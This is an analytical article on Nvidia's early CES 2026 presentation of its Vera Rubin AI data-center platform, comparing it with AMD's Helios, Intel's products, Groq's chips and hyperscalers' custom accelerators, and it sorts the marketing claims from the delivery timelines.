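# Nvidia's early unveiling of Vera Rubin at CES 2026 and the competition behind it

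## What Nvidia showed at CES and in what sense it was early

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's family of chips for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented it in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, in his opening speech at CES, a yearly trade show best known for consumer electronics. The platform is named after the astronomer Vera Rubin and succeeds Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was selling at the time. Huang said Vera Rubin was "in full production" (Nvidia, 2026), and the company promised products for the second half of the year.

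Nvidia normally keeps the details of a new data-center chip for GTC, its spring developer conference in San Jose, but it presented Vera Rubin at CES, ten weeks before GTC 2026. Much of the press took the timing as a response to competition from chip sellers such as AMD and Intel and from customers such as Google that design their own chips. That interpretation depends on whether Nvidia brought forward the announcement, the manufacturing or the delivery of machines.

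### Accelerators, racks and tokens

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic in AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has relatively few fast cores and suits step-by-step work, while an accelerator has thousands of simpler units that calculate at the same time. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because they were originally designed to draw video-game images.

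A computer trains a language model on vast amounts of text by repeatedly checking how well the model predicts what comes next and slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of accelerators and weeks or months. Inference, or running the finished model, happens each time somebody sends a chatbot a question. The model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text roughly as long as a short word, and usually produces them one after another. It must read parameters from memory again for every new token, so the accelerator is often limited more by the speed of its memory than by the speed of its arithmetic. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips right beside the processor. Rubin uses the fourth generation, HBM4.

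The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, and the chips that share a model must constantly exchange results. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of accelerators linked fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. Nvidia's version for this generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72. In the technical blog post that its partner WWT republished, Nvidia justified designing at this level by arguing that performance has to hold up in working data centers, not only in tests of single components.

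Buyers who run models at scale compare machines by cost per token. In its simplest form:

cost per token = hourly cost of owning and running the machine ÷ tokens it produces per hour

As an invented example, suppose a rack costs $300 an hour, including purchase price, power and cooling, and produces 100 million tokens in that hour. Its tokens cost $3 per million. If a newer rack costs $600 an hour and produces 2 billion tokens, its tokens cost 30 cents per million. The newer rack costs twice as much per hour but a tenth as much per token, which is how Nvidia can raise prices with each generation and still tell customers that they save money. Cost per token also depends on the model, the length of the questions and answers, and how long users will wait, and a seller can choose all of these.

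### Six chips and one rack

The press release from Nvidia (2026) lists six new chips. The Rubin GPU does the heavy arithmetic. The Vera CPU, with 88 cores, feeds it data and coordinates the work. The NVLink 6 switch connects the GPUs inside a rack to one another. The ConnectX-9 network card links the machines to the wider data center, and the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch directs traffic between racks. BlueField-4, a "data processing unit", takes over networking, storage and security tasks. A model working through a long task keeps a growing store of what it has already read. In a newer role, BlueField-4 lets that store spill over from the GPU's memory into cheaper storage, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains. At GTC on 16 March 2026, Nvidia (2026) raised the count to seven by adding Groq 3, a separate inference accelerator, to the platform.

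ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) gives the fullest same-day account of the hardware. A Rubin GPU, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, has two large pieces of silicon in one package, with 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell. It has 288 GB of HBM4 memory, the same capacity as Blackwell Ultra, the improved Blackwell of 2025, but Nvidia gave the memory's speed as 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's. Peak computing speed is 50 petaflops for running models and 35 petaflops for training them, where a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Both figures are for NVFP4, an Nvidia number format that stores each value in only four bits, trading precision for speed.

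An NVL72 rack holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, with 20.7 terabytes of HBM4. At 50 petaflops per GPU, the rack reaches 3.6 exaflops for running models, and it reaches 2.5 exaflops for training. Nvidia also redesigned the cabinet around cable-free trays and told reporters that assembly time had fallen from 100 minutes to six. For customers who want to keep conventional x86 processors, such as those from Intel and AMD, Nvidia offers the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller board with eight Rubin GPUs.

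Nvidia said the gain over Blackwell was five times for running models and 3.5 times for training, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Some reports confused the two figures, including TechSpot (2026), which gave the fivefold gain as a training figure.

The fivefold figure also compares a "sparse" figure for Rubin with a "dense" one for Blackwell. A dense figure counts the calculations a chip actually carries out. A sparse figure also counts calculations it can skip, typically because one of the numbers is zero. On its product page for the rack, Nvidia marks the 50 petaflops as sparse and the 35 as dense. In its slides for GTC in March 2025, Nvidia (2025) rated the Blackwell Ultra rack at 1.1 exaflops dense and at 1.5 times the original Blackwell rack, which works out at about 10 petaflops for each original Blackwell GPU. In dense figures, Rubin does about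 3.5 times the arithmetic of the original Blackwell and about 2.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra, which does 15 petaflops.

Nvidia's answer is that Rubin compresses data in hardware as it runs and preserves accuracy. If that holds for a given model, the user benefits from the higher figure, but whether it holds depends on software and models as much as on the chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, by an engineer writing as chuanli11 (2026), sorted the January figures along these lines within a week. It listed the 2.74-fold gain in memory speed over the Blackwell Ultra rack under specifications, and the gain in computing speed, which it put at anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times, under Nvidia's marketing claims.

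### The claims about cost and training

Nvidia's two main claims were that Rubin would cut the cost per token by "up to 10x" compared with Blackwell and that it would need a quarter as many GPUs to train mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialized sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the GPUs must exchange a lot of data because the sub-networks sit on different chips. Such models therefore benefit the most from fast links inside a rack.

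Both figures are Nvidia's own and apply to particular workloads. The cost claim is for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. In a June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia plots the cost per million tokens against waits of 20 to 40 seconds for an answer, and its product page ties the tenfold saving to "highly interactive" use. Nvidia does not promise the same saving to a company that runs models overnight, with nobody waiting for answers.

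The training claim is for a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Nvidia labels the result as projected. It gives the same ratio for a smaller case, in which the eight-GPU board is used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens.

The training claim is easier to believe from the specifications alone. If each GPU does 3.5 times as much dense arithmetic and the links between GPUs are twice as fast, training with a quarter as many GPUs is close to what one would expect. The tenfold cut in cost is larger than the gain in arithmetic by either measure, and larger than the gain in memory speed, even before accounting for the price of a Rubin rack. It must therefore come from how the parts work together at one chosen response speed.

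Nvidia's choice of baseline also makes Rubin's gains look larger. In the footnotes to both claims, Nvidia compares Rubin with the GB200 NVL72, the original Blackwell rack, although its own schedule had the faster Blackwell Ultra shipping from the second half of 2025. A customer deciding in January 2026 whether to buy immediately or wait for Rubin would have wanted a comparison with Blackwell Ultra.

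Later measurements went in Nvidia's favor, though Nvidia published them. In July 2026 Nvidia reported that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's hardware, had measured ten times more output per megawatt on Vera Rubin than on a Blackwell rack, using DeepSeek-R1. Output per megawatt is a close proxy for cost when an operator has a fixed supply of electricity. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports 30 times the output per megawatt and a token cost 35 times lower, on recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The range from 10 to 35 reflects the workload as much as the machine, but these results make it hard to dismiss the January claim as invented.

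### What Nvidia had already disclosed

Huang first named Rubin well before CES, on 2 June 2024, the eve of the Computex trade show in Taiwan. King and Savov (2024) reported that he planned it for 2026. *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX* (Caulfield), Nvidia's own account of the speech, also mentions the Vera CPU, the sixth generation of NVLink and Huang's promise of new products on a "one-year rhythm". Nvidia had launched Blackwell less than three months earlier, at GTC in March (Techgoondu, 2024).

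| Platform | Date | Event | What Nvidia disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | March 2022 | GTC | Full presentation |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | GTC | Full presentation |
| Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | Computex, Taipei | Name; planned for 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | March 2025 | GTC | Specifications; second half of 2025 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | Computex, Taipei | Name; planned for 2026 |
| Rubin | March 2025 | GTC | Main specifications; second half of 2026 |
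| Rubin | January 2026 | CES, Las Vegas | Six chips, cost and training claims, production status; second half of 2026 |

The March 2025 presentation matters most here. Newsio's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra and Rubin AI chips* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report, says that Huang revealed Vera Rubin there and expected it to ship in 2026. The slides from that event already included the delivery date and most of the numbers that were widely reported ten months later: 50 petaflops per GPU, 288 GB of HBM4, 3.6 exaflops per rack, 88 CPU cores, and 260 terabytes per second across the links inside the rack.

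Nvidia renamed the rack between the two presentations, so a reader comparing them may not realize it is the same one. In 2025 Nvidia called it the NVL144, after the 144 pieces of GPU silicon inside. By CES it was counting packages, which contain two pieces each, and called the rack the NVL72.

In January, Nvidia added the training speed in NVFP4, the transistor count, comparisons with Blackwell, a list of customers and news about production. It also raised the stated memory speed of a Rubin GPU to 22 terabytes per second, from 13 in the March 2025 slides. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had asked its memory suppliers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4 to catch up with AMD's competing accelerator, the MI450. The suppliers struggled to reach them, and SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to come in nearer 20 terabytes per second.

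It was about right. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet still listed memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, with a note that all values were preliminary, but by late November the product page listed 19.2. The speed of each GPU's links also fell, from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. Neither change ruins the product, but part of what Nvidia disclosed in January was a target, and buyers who planned around the exact figures had to revise them.

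### Three senses of "early"

Nvidia disclosed the details about two months earlier than usual, and insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* describes the surprise of those who had expected to wait for GTC. Only the details that were new in January came early, since the name had already been public for 19 months and the main specifications for nearly ten.

It is harder to judge whether production was early. When Huang showed a Vera Rubin board some time before CES, TechSpot reported that he expected the GPUs to enter mass production in the second half of 2026. In the first week of January, Nvidia said the chips were in "full production", which sounds like a gain of six months or more but did not mean that it was shipping systems in volume. All six chips had come back from the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track,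 Demand Is Strong* (2026). Nvidia executives told Reuters that AI firms were already testing them in the company's labs, as RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* (2026) relates. ServeTheHome, on the same evidence, wrote that the hardware was not shipping and that the production ramp would not begin until the second half of the year. The chips' status was still real news, because a complex chip can come back from the factory with faults that take months to fix.

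Nvidia delivered Vera Rubin on schedule, not early. In March 2025 it had promised the platform for the second half of 2026, and it repeated that date at CES. In November 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported the platform's first quarter of substantial sales.

Several news reports confused an early announcement with early production. In *Nvidia speeds up chip release as AI competition intensifies*, Hoffman (2026) wrote for the news site Semafor that Nvidia was "pulling forward production schedules". Her reason was that the company usually unveils its chips in spring, but an earlier unveiling doesn't show that production was moved up. She then treated the earlier schedule as a sign of escalating competition. Rushing production adds cost and risk, so it would suggest that Nvidia was worried about its rivals. Giving a talk in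 January instead of March costs almost nothing, so it is weaker evidence of that worry.

In The Verge, Bonifield's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin AI computing platform at CES 2026* (2026) called the event an "early launch". Judging by the summary in Briefly's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin AI computing platform at CES 2026* (2026), the article still gave the second half of 2026 for the products themselves, so its only problem is the imprecise word "early". TechSpot's January report says Nvidia unveiled the architecture "months ahead of schedule" and moves availability up to "mid-2026", but it closes with analysts who took the news as a sign that development and manufacturing "remain on track". These claims conflict unless "ahead of schedule" refers only to the announcement.

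Other outlets were clear about the timing. ServeTheHome summed up the launch as an "everything remains on schedule" announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) includes the delivery date in its headline. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) called the early reveal an interesting marketing strategy, surely meant to scare competitors, and immediately noted that the chips were not coming until the second half of the year.

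## Competition from AMD, Intel and other chip sellers

AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, are merchant chip sellers, which sell chips to any buyer. Both presented new products at CES on 5 January 2026, the same day as Nvidia, but only AMD presented a rival to Vera Rubin.

### AMD's announcements on the same day

In her keynote, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, gave what AMD called an "early look" at Helios, its first rack-scale system. A Helios rack holds 72 of AMD's MI455X accelerators and delivers up to 3 exaflops, according to AMD's press release (2026). Contracts and news reports often call the chip the MI450, after its series. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, joined Su on stage. He was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had placed a very large order with AMD three months earlier.

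AMD had announced Helios at its own conference in June 2025 and shown a rack that October. So Nvidia and AMD both described machines at CES that they had already named but that were not yet available to buy.

The MI440X, one of two newer parts of AMD's keynote, is an accelerator for companies that run AI on their own premises. It comes in groups of eight that fit into existing data centers, much like Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin board. What happened to it later is unclear. By late 2026, AMD's product page for this chip family listed only the MI455X and the MI430X, a scientific model that AMD expected in 2027.

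Su also previewed the MI500 series, planned for 2027, and promised up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X of 2023. According to a footnote in the press release, AMD compared a whole rack of MI500s with a single board of eight MI300Xs, so much of the gain comes from counting more chips. The figure is also a projection of peak speed.

### Helios and the Vera Rubin NVL72 compared

AMD's previous generation could link only eight GPUs into one fast group, as Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) notes, while Nvidia had offered groups of 72 since Blackwell. Large models that needed dozens of closely linked chips were therefore awkward to run on AMD's hardware, however good each chip was. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* calls Helios AMD's first system to truly compete with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

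| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| Peak speed with four-bit numbers | 2.9 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops sparse, 2.5 dense |
| HBM4 memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth, as given in January 2026 | 1.4 petabytes per second | 1.6 petabytes per second |
| Memory bandwidth, latest figure | 1.7 petabytes per second | 1.4 petabytes per second |
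| Links inside the rack, latest figure | 260 TB per second | 216 TB per second |
| Delivery date promised before or at CES | From the third quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |

Whether AMD's Helios or Nvidia's NVL72 calculates faster depends on which of Nvidia's two speed figures one uses. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reports that AMD says Helios has 15% more computing power than the NVL72. Footnotes on AMD's product page show that this comparison uses Nvidia's dense figure. Against the sparse figure that Nvidia advertises, Helios is about 19% slower. The companies also use different four-bit number formats. Nvidia's scales numbers in smaller groups, which helps preserve accuracy, so a model that works well in one format may need more care in the other.

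AMD's lead in memory capacity is more solid. An MI455X carries 432 GB of HBM4, 50% more than a Rubin GPU, because it has 12 stacks of memory to Rubin's eight. With more memory, an operator can fit a given model on fewer chips or keep more users' conversations in fast memory. But rack-to-rack comparisons slightly overstate AMD's advantage, since Helios uses a double-width cabinet based on a design from Meta. AMD's product page describes Helios as a reference design that other manufacturers build and sell under their own names, so the finished machines may vary.

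The bandwidth figure for links inside the rack is the most data the chips could exchange if every connection were busy. It doesn't measure how long each message takes or how well the system copes when a cable or chip fails. Nvidia's NVLink is in its sixth generation, and the company has already run it across 72 GPUs in Blackwell systems. AMD's Helios runs UALink, a newer open standard, over Ethernet hardware, and is the company's first attempt at this scale. Helios could match Nvidia's rated bandwidth and still lose time when a mixture-of-experts model exchanges data among all 72 chips.

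Software may matter more than either. A chip reaches its peak figure only if every arithmetic unit always has numbers to work on, and the software determines how close a real model comes to that. Most AI developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is open source and younger, and moving a model to it can mean rewriting the parts that most affect its speed.

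AMD's largest customers have good reason to help with that work. When AMD launched Helios commercially in July 2026, it announced that its engineers and Anthropic's would use the AI model Claude to tune programs for AMD's GPUs. OpenAI was adapting its models using Triton, its own programming language, which works with both AMD and Nvidia chips. If AI can do most of the rewriting, CUDA will protect Nvidia less than it used to. Companies without such engineering teams will probably benefit later.

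A fair comparison would run the same models on both racks, at the same response speeds and at known prices. At launch, AMD claimed that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than its leading competitor. According to a footnote in the release (AMD, 2026), this figure is an estimate for both machines, based on Kimi K2 Thinking with the same input and output lengths as Nvidia's tenfold cost claim. It averages over slow, medium and fast responses, whereas Nvidia's claim is for highly interactive use.

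The estimate also relies on AMD's projection of what an hour on each company's GPUs would cost. If the hourly cost of Helios relative to the NVL72 were 30% higher than AMD assumed, the advantage would disappear. In November, with the first racks running, Su told analysts that performance was "very strong", which is encouraging but doesn't quantify it.

### The change in Rubin's memory bandwidth

AMD's clearest influence on Vera Rubin is in the speed of its memory. Every stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data connections to the processor, so an accelerator's memory bandwidth follows from a short formula:

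bandwidth = number of stacks × 2,048 × bits per second on each connection ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits into bytes. With eight stacks at 6.4 gigabits per second, Rubin gets 13.1 terabytes per second. This matches the 13 terabytes per second that Nvidia gave at GTC in March 2025, and SemiAnalysis confirms the 6.4-gigabit speed. The arithmetic shows that this figure is for one GPU, although Wccftech listed it among the specifications of the whole rack. With 12 stacks at the same speed, AMD's chip gets 19.7 terabytes per second, close to the 19.6 that AMD first advertised.

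In June 2025, AMD said that its next chips would have 50% more memory capacity and bandwidth than Vera Rubin at roughly equal computing speed, as CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs* reported. Both advantages came from using 12 memory stacks, compared with Rubin's eight. Nvidia would have had to redesign Rubin's package to add stacks, so it could catch up on bandwidth more quickly by running the existing eight faster.

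| Date | Rubin, TB per second | MI455X, TB per second |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | Not yet announced |
| October 2025 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 19.6 |
| July 2026 | 22 | 23.3 |
| Late November 2026 | 19.2 | 23.3 |

Nvidia revealed most of the increase well before CES. It confirmed the 20.5 TB/s figure in September 2025, when it announced another chip, the Rubin CPX, and raised it to 22 TB/s at CES. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) cited SemiAnalysis and presented the last increase as a way to ensure Nvidia beat the MI455X. The article also dated the earlier figure to GTC 2025, but a rise of about 10% makes sense only against the September figure.

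Two research firms connected the change to AMD. SemiAnalysis thought that Nvidia was trying to catch up with the MI450. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) reports that Nvidia had asked for 10 gigabits per second on each connection as AMD prepared to launch Helios. TweakTown was repeating SemiAnalysis, so its report adds little.

Neither firm quotes Nvidia on its motive, and faster memory would have made Rubin a better product even without a competitor. But that was also true in March 2025, when Nvidia planned for only 13 terabytes per second. AMD made its public boast three months later, and Nvidia made its request to suppliers soon after. This timing makes it likely that AMD influenced the request, but does not prove it.

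In January 2026 TrendForce reported that Nvidia had again raised the memory speed it required in the third quarter of 2025, to more than 11 gigabits per second, according to a summary on I-Connect007. TrendForce said the higher specifications, along with changes in Nvidia's strategy, had delayed mass production of HBM4 to the end of March 2026. Competition with AMD therefore seems to have delayed an important part of Rubin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia responded to AMD by bringing production forward.

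Nvidia did not keep its lead in memory bandwidth. AMD raised the speed of its own memory to about 7.6 gigabits per second on each connection and reached 23.3 terabytes per second by using a very wide memory interface. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* points out that each connection is still slower than in AMD's previous generation. The disadvantage of the wide interface is that AMD's engineers must route almost 25,000 connections inside one package.

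Nvidia's approach depended on suppliers making large quantities of very fast memory. It now lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, or about 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection, which is less than it was asking for in September 2025. Nvidia gives no reason for the reduction on its product page, but TrendForce had warned that Nvidia cared most about getting enough memory and might abandon the upgrade if supply was short or if power use and costs rose too much.

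### AMD's orders and deliveries in 2026

AMD's largest announced order came from OpenAI in October 2025. It covers 6 gigawatts of accelerators, starting with the MI450 series in the second half of 2026, according to AllMind AI's summary in *(AMD) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Buyers measure such orders by how much electricity the machines will use. Nvidia's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, so a gigawatt would power very roughly 400,000 accelerators of this generation.

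As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed the hardware and AMD's share price rose. The order is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI preferred AMD's product at the normal price. Such arrangements have begun to affect AMD's accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a $1.1 billion change in the value of warrants (rights to buy its shares) held by customers (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

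Other customers followed. Oracle planned to install about 50,000 of the GPUs (Tom's Hardware, 2025), enough to fill almost 700 Helios racks. In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to take up to 2 gigawatts. Meta was designing data centers with AMD "for gigawatt-scale deployments" and had started testing its software on Helios.

These companies all remained Nvidia customers. In its March 2026 announcement, Nvidia named Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as future users of Vera Rubin, and Oracle and Microsoft planned to offer it in their clouds. Large buyers wanted more accelerators than any one company could supply, and a second supplier also gave them bargaining power. AMD could therefore win very large orders without reducing Nvidia's sales.

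AMD had promised Helios from the third quarter of 2026, but for part of the year it was unclear whether it could deliver on time. The Next Web reported that only engineering samples would be ready in the second half of 2026, with mass production starting in the second quarter of 2027.

On 23 July AMD announced that Helios was in "full production", the same phrase Nvidia had used in January (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). Like Nvidia, AMD made the announcement before delivery, and it expected to ship the first systems by the end of September.

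AMD appears to have met that date. Su said in November that the company had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* (Hsiao, 2026) describes this more modestly as the first Helios shipments to bring in revenue.

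AMD shipped its first Helios racks earlier than The Next Web's schedule had indicated, but it has not said how many. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo were only due to start selling Helios in the fourth quarter, and most of the large orders are still unfilled. AMD and its customers were planning about 3 gigawatts for 2027.

AMD's data-center revenue rose 97%, from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $8.5 billion a year later. That total includes EPYC server CPUs as well as the accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and AMD did not give a separate figure for accelerators. Su said that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. If CPU sales grew by more than 100%, the rest of the division, including accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%.

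Nvidia still sells far more than AMD. Vera Rubin alone brought Nvidia about $20 billion in its first quarter of substantial sales, more than twice the revenue of AMD's entire data-center business in a mostly overlapping quarter. Sales of Helios had barely started by then, so the figures do not show how the two racks will compare in 2027. In January 2026, AMD was therefore a much greater threat to Nvidia's future growth than to its sales at the time.

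### Intel's laptop chip and its data-center plans

Intel's main product at CES was Panther Lake, a laptop processor sold as Core Ultra Series 3. It was very important to Intel because it was the first product made with the company's new 18A manufacturing process. It competes with laptop chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and is not an alternative to Rubin for AI data centers. Reports that listed Intel's CES launch among the pressures on Nvidia conflated the laptop and data center markets.

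Intel has had little success selling data-center accelerators. It launched Gaudi 3 in 2024 but missed that year's target of $500 million in Gaudi sales, a small sum by Nvidia's standards. In January 2025 it decided to use the planned successor, Falcon Shores, only as an internal test chip rather than sell it. Its next rack-scale project was Jaguar Shores.

In October 2025 Intel also announced Crescent Island, an air-cooled GPU for running models rather than training them. It has 160 GB of LPDDR5X memory, which is cheaper and much slower than HBM4. Intel planned to give customers samples for testing in the second half of 2026, too late for the chip to take many orders from Vera Rubin that year. The chip's design suggests that Intel was aiming at buyers who care more about modest running costs than about running the largest models.

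AMD's July 2026 announcement gives a rough idea of Intel's competitive position at the time. AMD compared its server processors with Intel's Xeon and Nvidia's Vera, but its accelerators only with Nvidia's.

Intel also works with Nvidia. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which would design x86 processors for Nvidia's AI systems. Both companies also make a sale when a customer buys Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin board to use with Intel processors.

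### Groq and chips built to run models

Several start-ups have avoided competing with Nvidia in training by designing chips only for running models. One of the best known was Groq (unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok), founded in 2016 by Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first AI chip. On 24 December 2025, 12 days before CES, Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to its technology and hire Ross and other senior staff. The reported price was about $20 billion. Groq formally remained independent and kept its cloud service, but Nvidia had obtained its designs and many of the people behind them.

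Groq's chips, called language processing units (LPUs), keep a model's parameters in SRAM, which is memory built into the processor. Data in SRAM has almost no distance to travel, so an LPU can produce each token very quickly. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each LPU can hold very little data. The Groq 3 LPX, the rack that Nvidia announced in March 2026, has 256 LPUs and 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB even at four bits per parameter, so it would fill roughly four of these racks before the operator stored any conversations.

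Nvidia's solution is to combine the two kinds of chip. Rubin GPUs provide the capacity, and both kinds share the work on every layer of the model for each token of the answer. Nvidia projected that the combination would produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters. It promotes the system mainly for "ultra-premium" services, whose customers pay extra for very fast answers. It promised the racks for the second half of 2026.

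Nvidia was moving toward specialized chips before the Groq deal. It designed the Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, to process long inputs, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The CPX therefore used GDDR7, which SemiAnalysis estimates costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. The seven Vera Rubin platform chips that Nvidia listed in March 2026 included Groq's but not the CPX.

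The Groq deal is better evidence of competitive pressure than the timing of Nvidia's CES speech. Nvidia presumably paid $20 billion because it believed that specialized chips could take a valuable part of the market for running models from its own GPUs. It may also have wanted something new to sell to customers who already owned its racks, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside. The results of the deal were not ready for CES, where none of the six chips came from Groq.

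AMD has since made similar moves. In July 2026 it announced a joint system with Cerebras, which also makes chips that help AI models answer very quickly. By November it had agreed to buy Taalas, a start-up that designs specialized chips for running models.

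## Chips designed by Nvidia's own customers

When Huang spoke at CES, AMD's Helios was still months from its first delivery, but Google and Amazon were already running their own AI chips in very large numbers. A custom accelerator is an AI chip that a company designs for its own data centers. Engineers also call it an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), and financial analysts often call it an XPU. Google's is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's is Trainium and Microsoft's is Maia. All three companies are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and they also buy Nvidia's GPUs in bulk.

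### Why a large buyer designs its own accelerator

Nvidia sells a GPU for far more than it costs to make. A company that designs its own chip avoids most of that markup but still pays its suppliers' markups. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) notes that Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom and has TSMC manufacture them. Both partners expect a profit, as do HBM suppliers.

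The designer can also leave out whatever its own programs don't need. Nvidia's customers include weather forecasters and film studios, while Google knows what most of its chips will be doing because it writes the models itself. Google designed the first TPUs more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The main part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple multiplying units that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. The chip uses each number it reads from memory in many multiplications before sending a result back, which saves energy and keeps the units busy. The grid is excellent at multiplying large tables of numbers but poor at most other things. Nvidia's GPUs contain similar but smaller units, alongside general-purpose ones that can run almost any parallel program.

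A buyer with a working chip of its own has more bargaining power, because it can credibly threaten to buy fewer GPUs. It also has a second source of accelerators when Nvidia's are sold out.

A company that designs its own chip, however, must pay for the design before it has any usable chips. Designing a large chip for a leading manufacturing process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to published estimates. Development takes two years or more, so engineers have to guess which kinds of AI model will matter when the chip arrives.

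A company that designs its own chip also needs software for it, which can take a long time to write. Google spent years building a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the TPU, and its researchers use programming tools that suit the compiler. But most outside developers use PyTorch, which works best on Nvidia's GPUs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google, which had been making TPUs for ten years, was working with Meta, PyTorch's original developer, to make TPUs run PyTorch programs well.

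A custom chip can also arrive late or perform poorly. In June 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft's next Maia chip had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, and would perform well below Blackwell. A company can respond to such a delay by buying chips from another supplier, but if it designed the delayed chip itself, it has already paid for the design.

### The volume at which a design pays for itself

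The number of chips a company needs before its own design saves money follows from a short formula:

break-even volume = fixed cost of design and software ÷ saving on each Nvidia accelerator replaced

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an Nvidia accelerator costs $40,000, and a company spends $1 billion on design and software for its own chip, which then costs $15,000 each to make. If the two chips do the same amount of work, the company saves $25,000 on each of its own chips and recovers the $1 billion after 40,000 of them.

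A company's first chip will probably do less work than an Nvidia GPU. If the company needs two of its chips to replace one GPU, the saving falls to $10,000. If the pair also costs $5,000 more in electricity, space and cabling over its life, the saving falls to $5,000.

| Assumption | Saving per Nvidia accelerator replaced | Nvidia accelerators to replace before break-even | Custom chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
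| Equal work per chip | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Half the work per chip | $10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Half the work and higher running costs | $5,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

From the first row to the last, the break-even volume rises fivefold and the number of custom chips needed rises tenfold, even though the price of the custom chip stays the same. This is why buyers look at total cost of ownership, which adds power, cooling, networking and staff to the purchase price. It is also why so few companies design their own accelerators, since a bank or a university cannot use 400,000 chips before the design is out of date, as a hyperscaler can.

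A delay can eliminate the saving. Suppose the custom chip arrives a year late, and by then Nvidia sells a GPU that does twice as much work for $50,000. The company would need four custom chips, for a total of $60,000, to replace one GPU. It would lose $10,000 on each replacement, so it could not recover the design cost however many chips it made.

The chip can matter most as leverage in price negotiations with Nvidia. If having its own chip gets the company a 10% discount on the 500,000 Nvidia accelerators it still buys, it saves $2 billion, twice what the chip cost to design, even if it hardly uses the chip. But in a shortage Nvidia can sell every GPU to other customers, so it has little reason to offer the discount.

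### The position before CES

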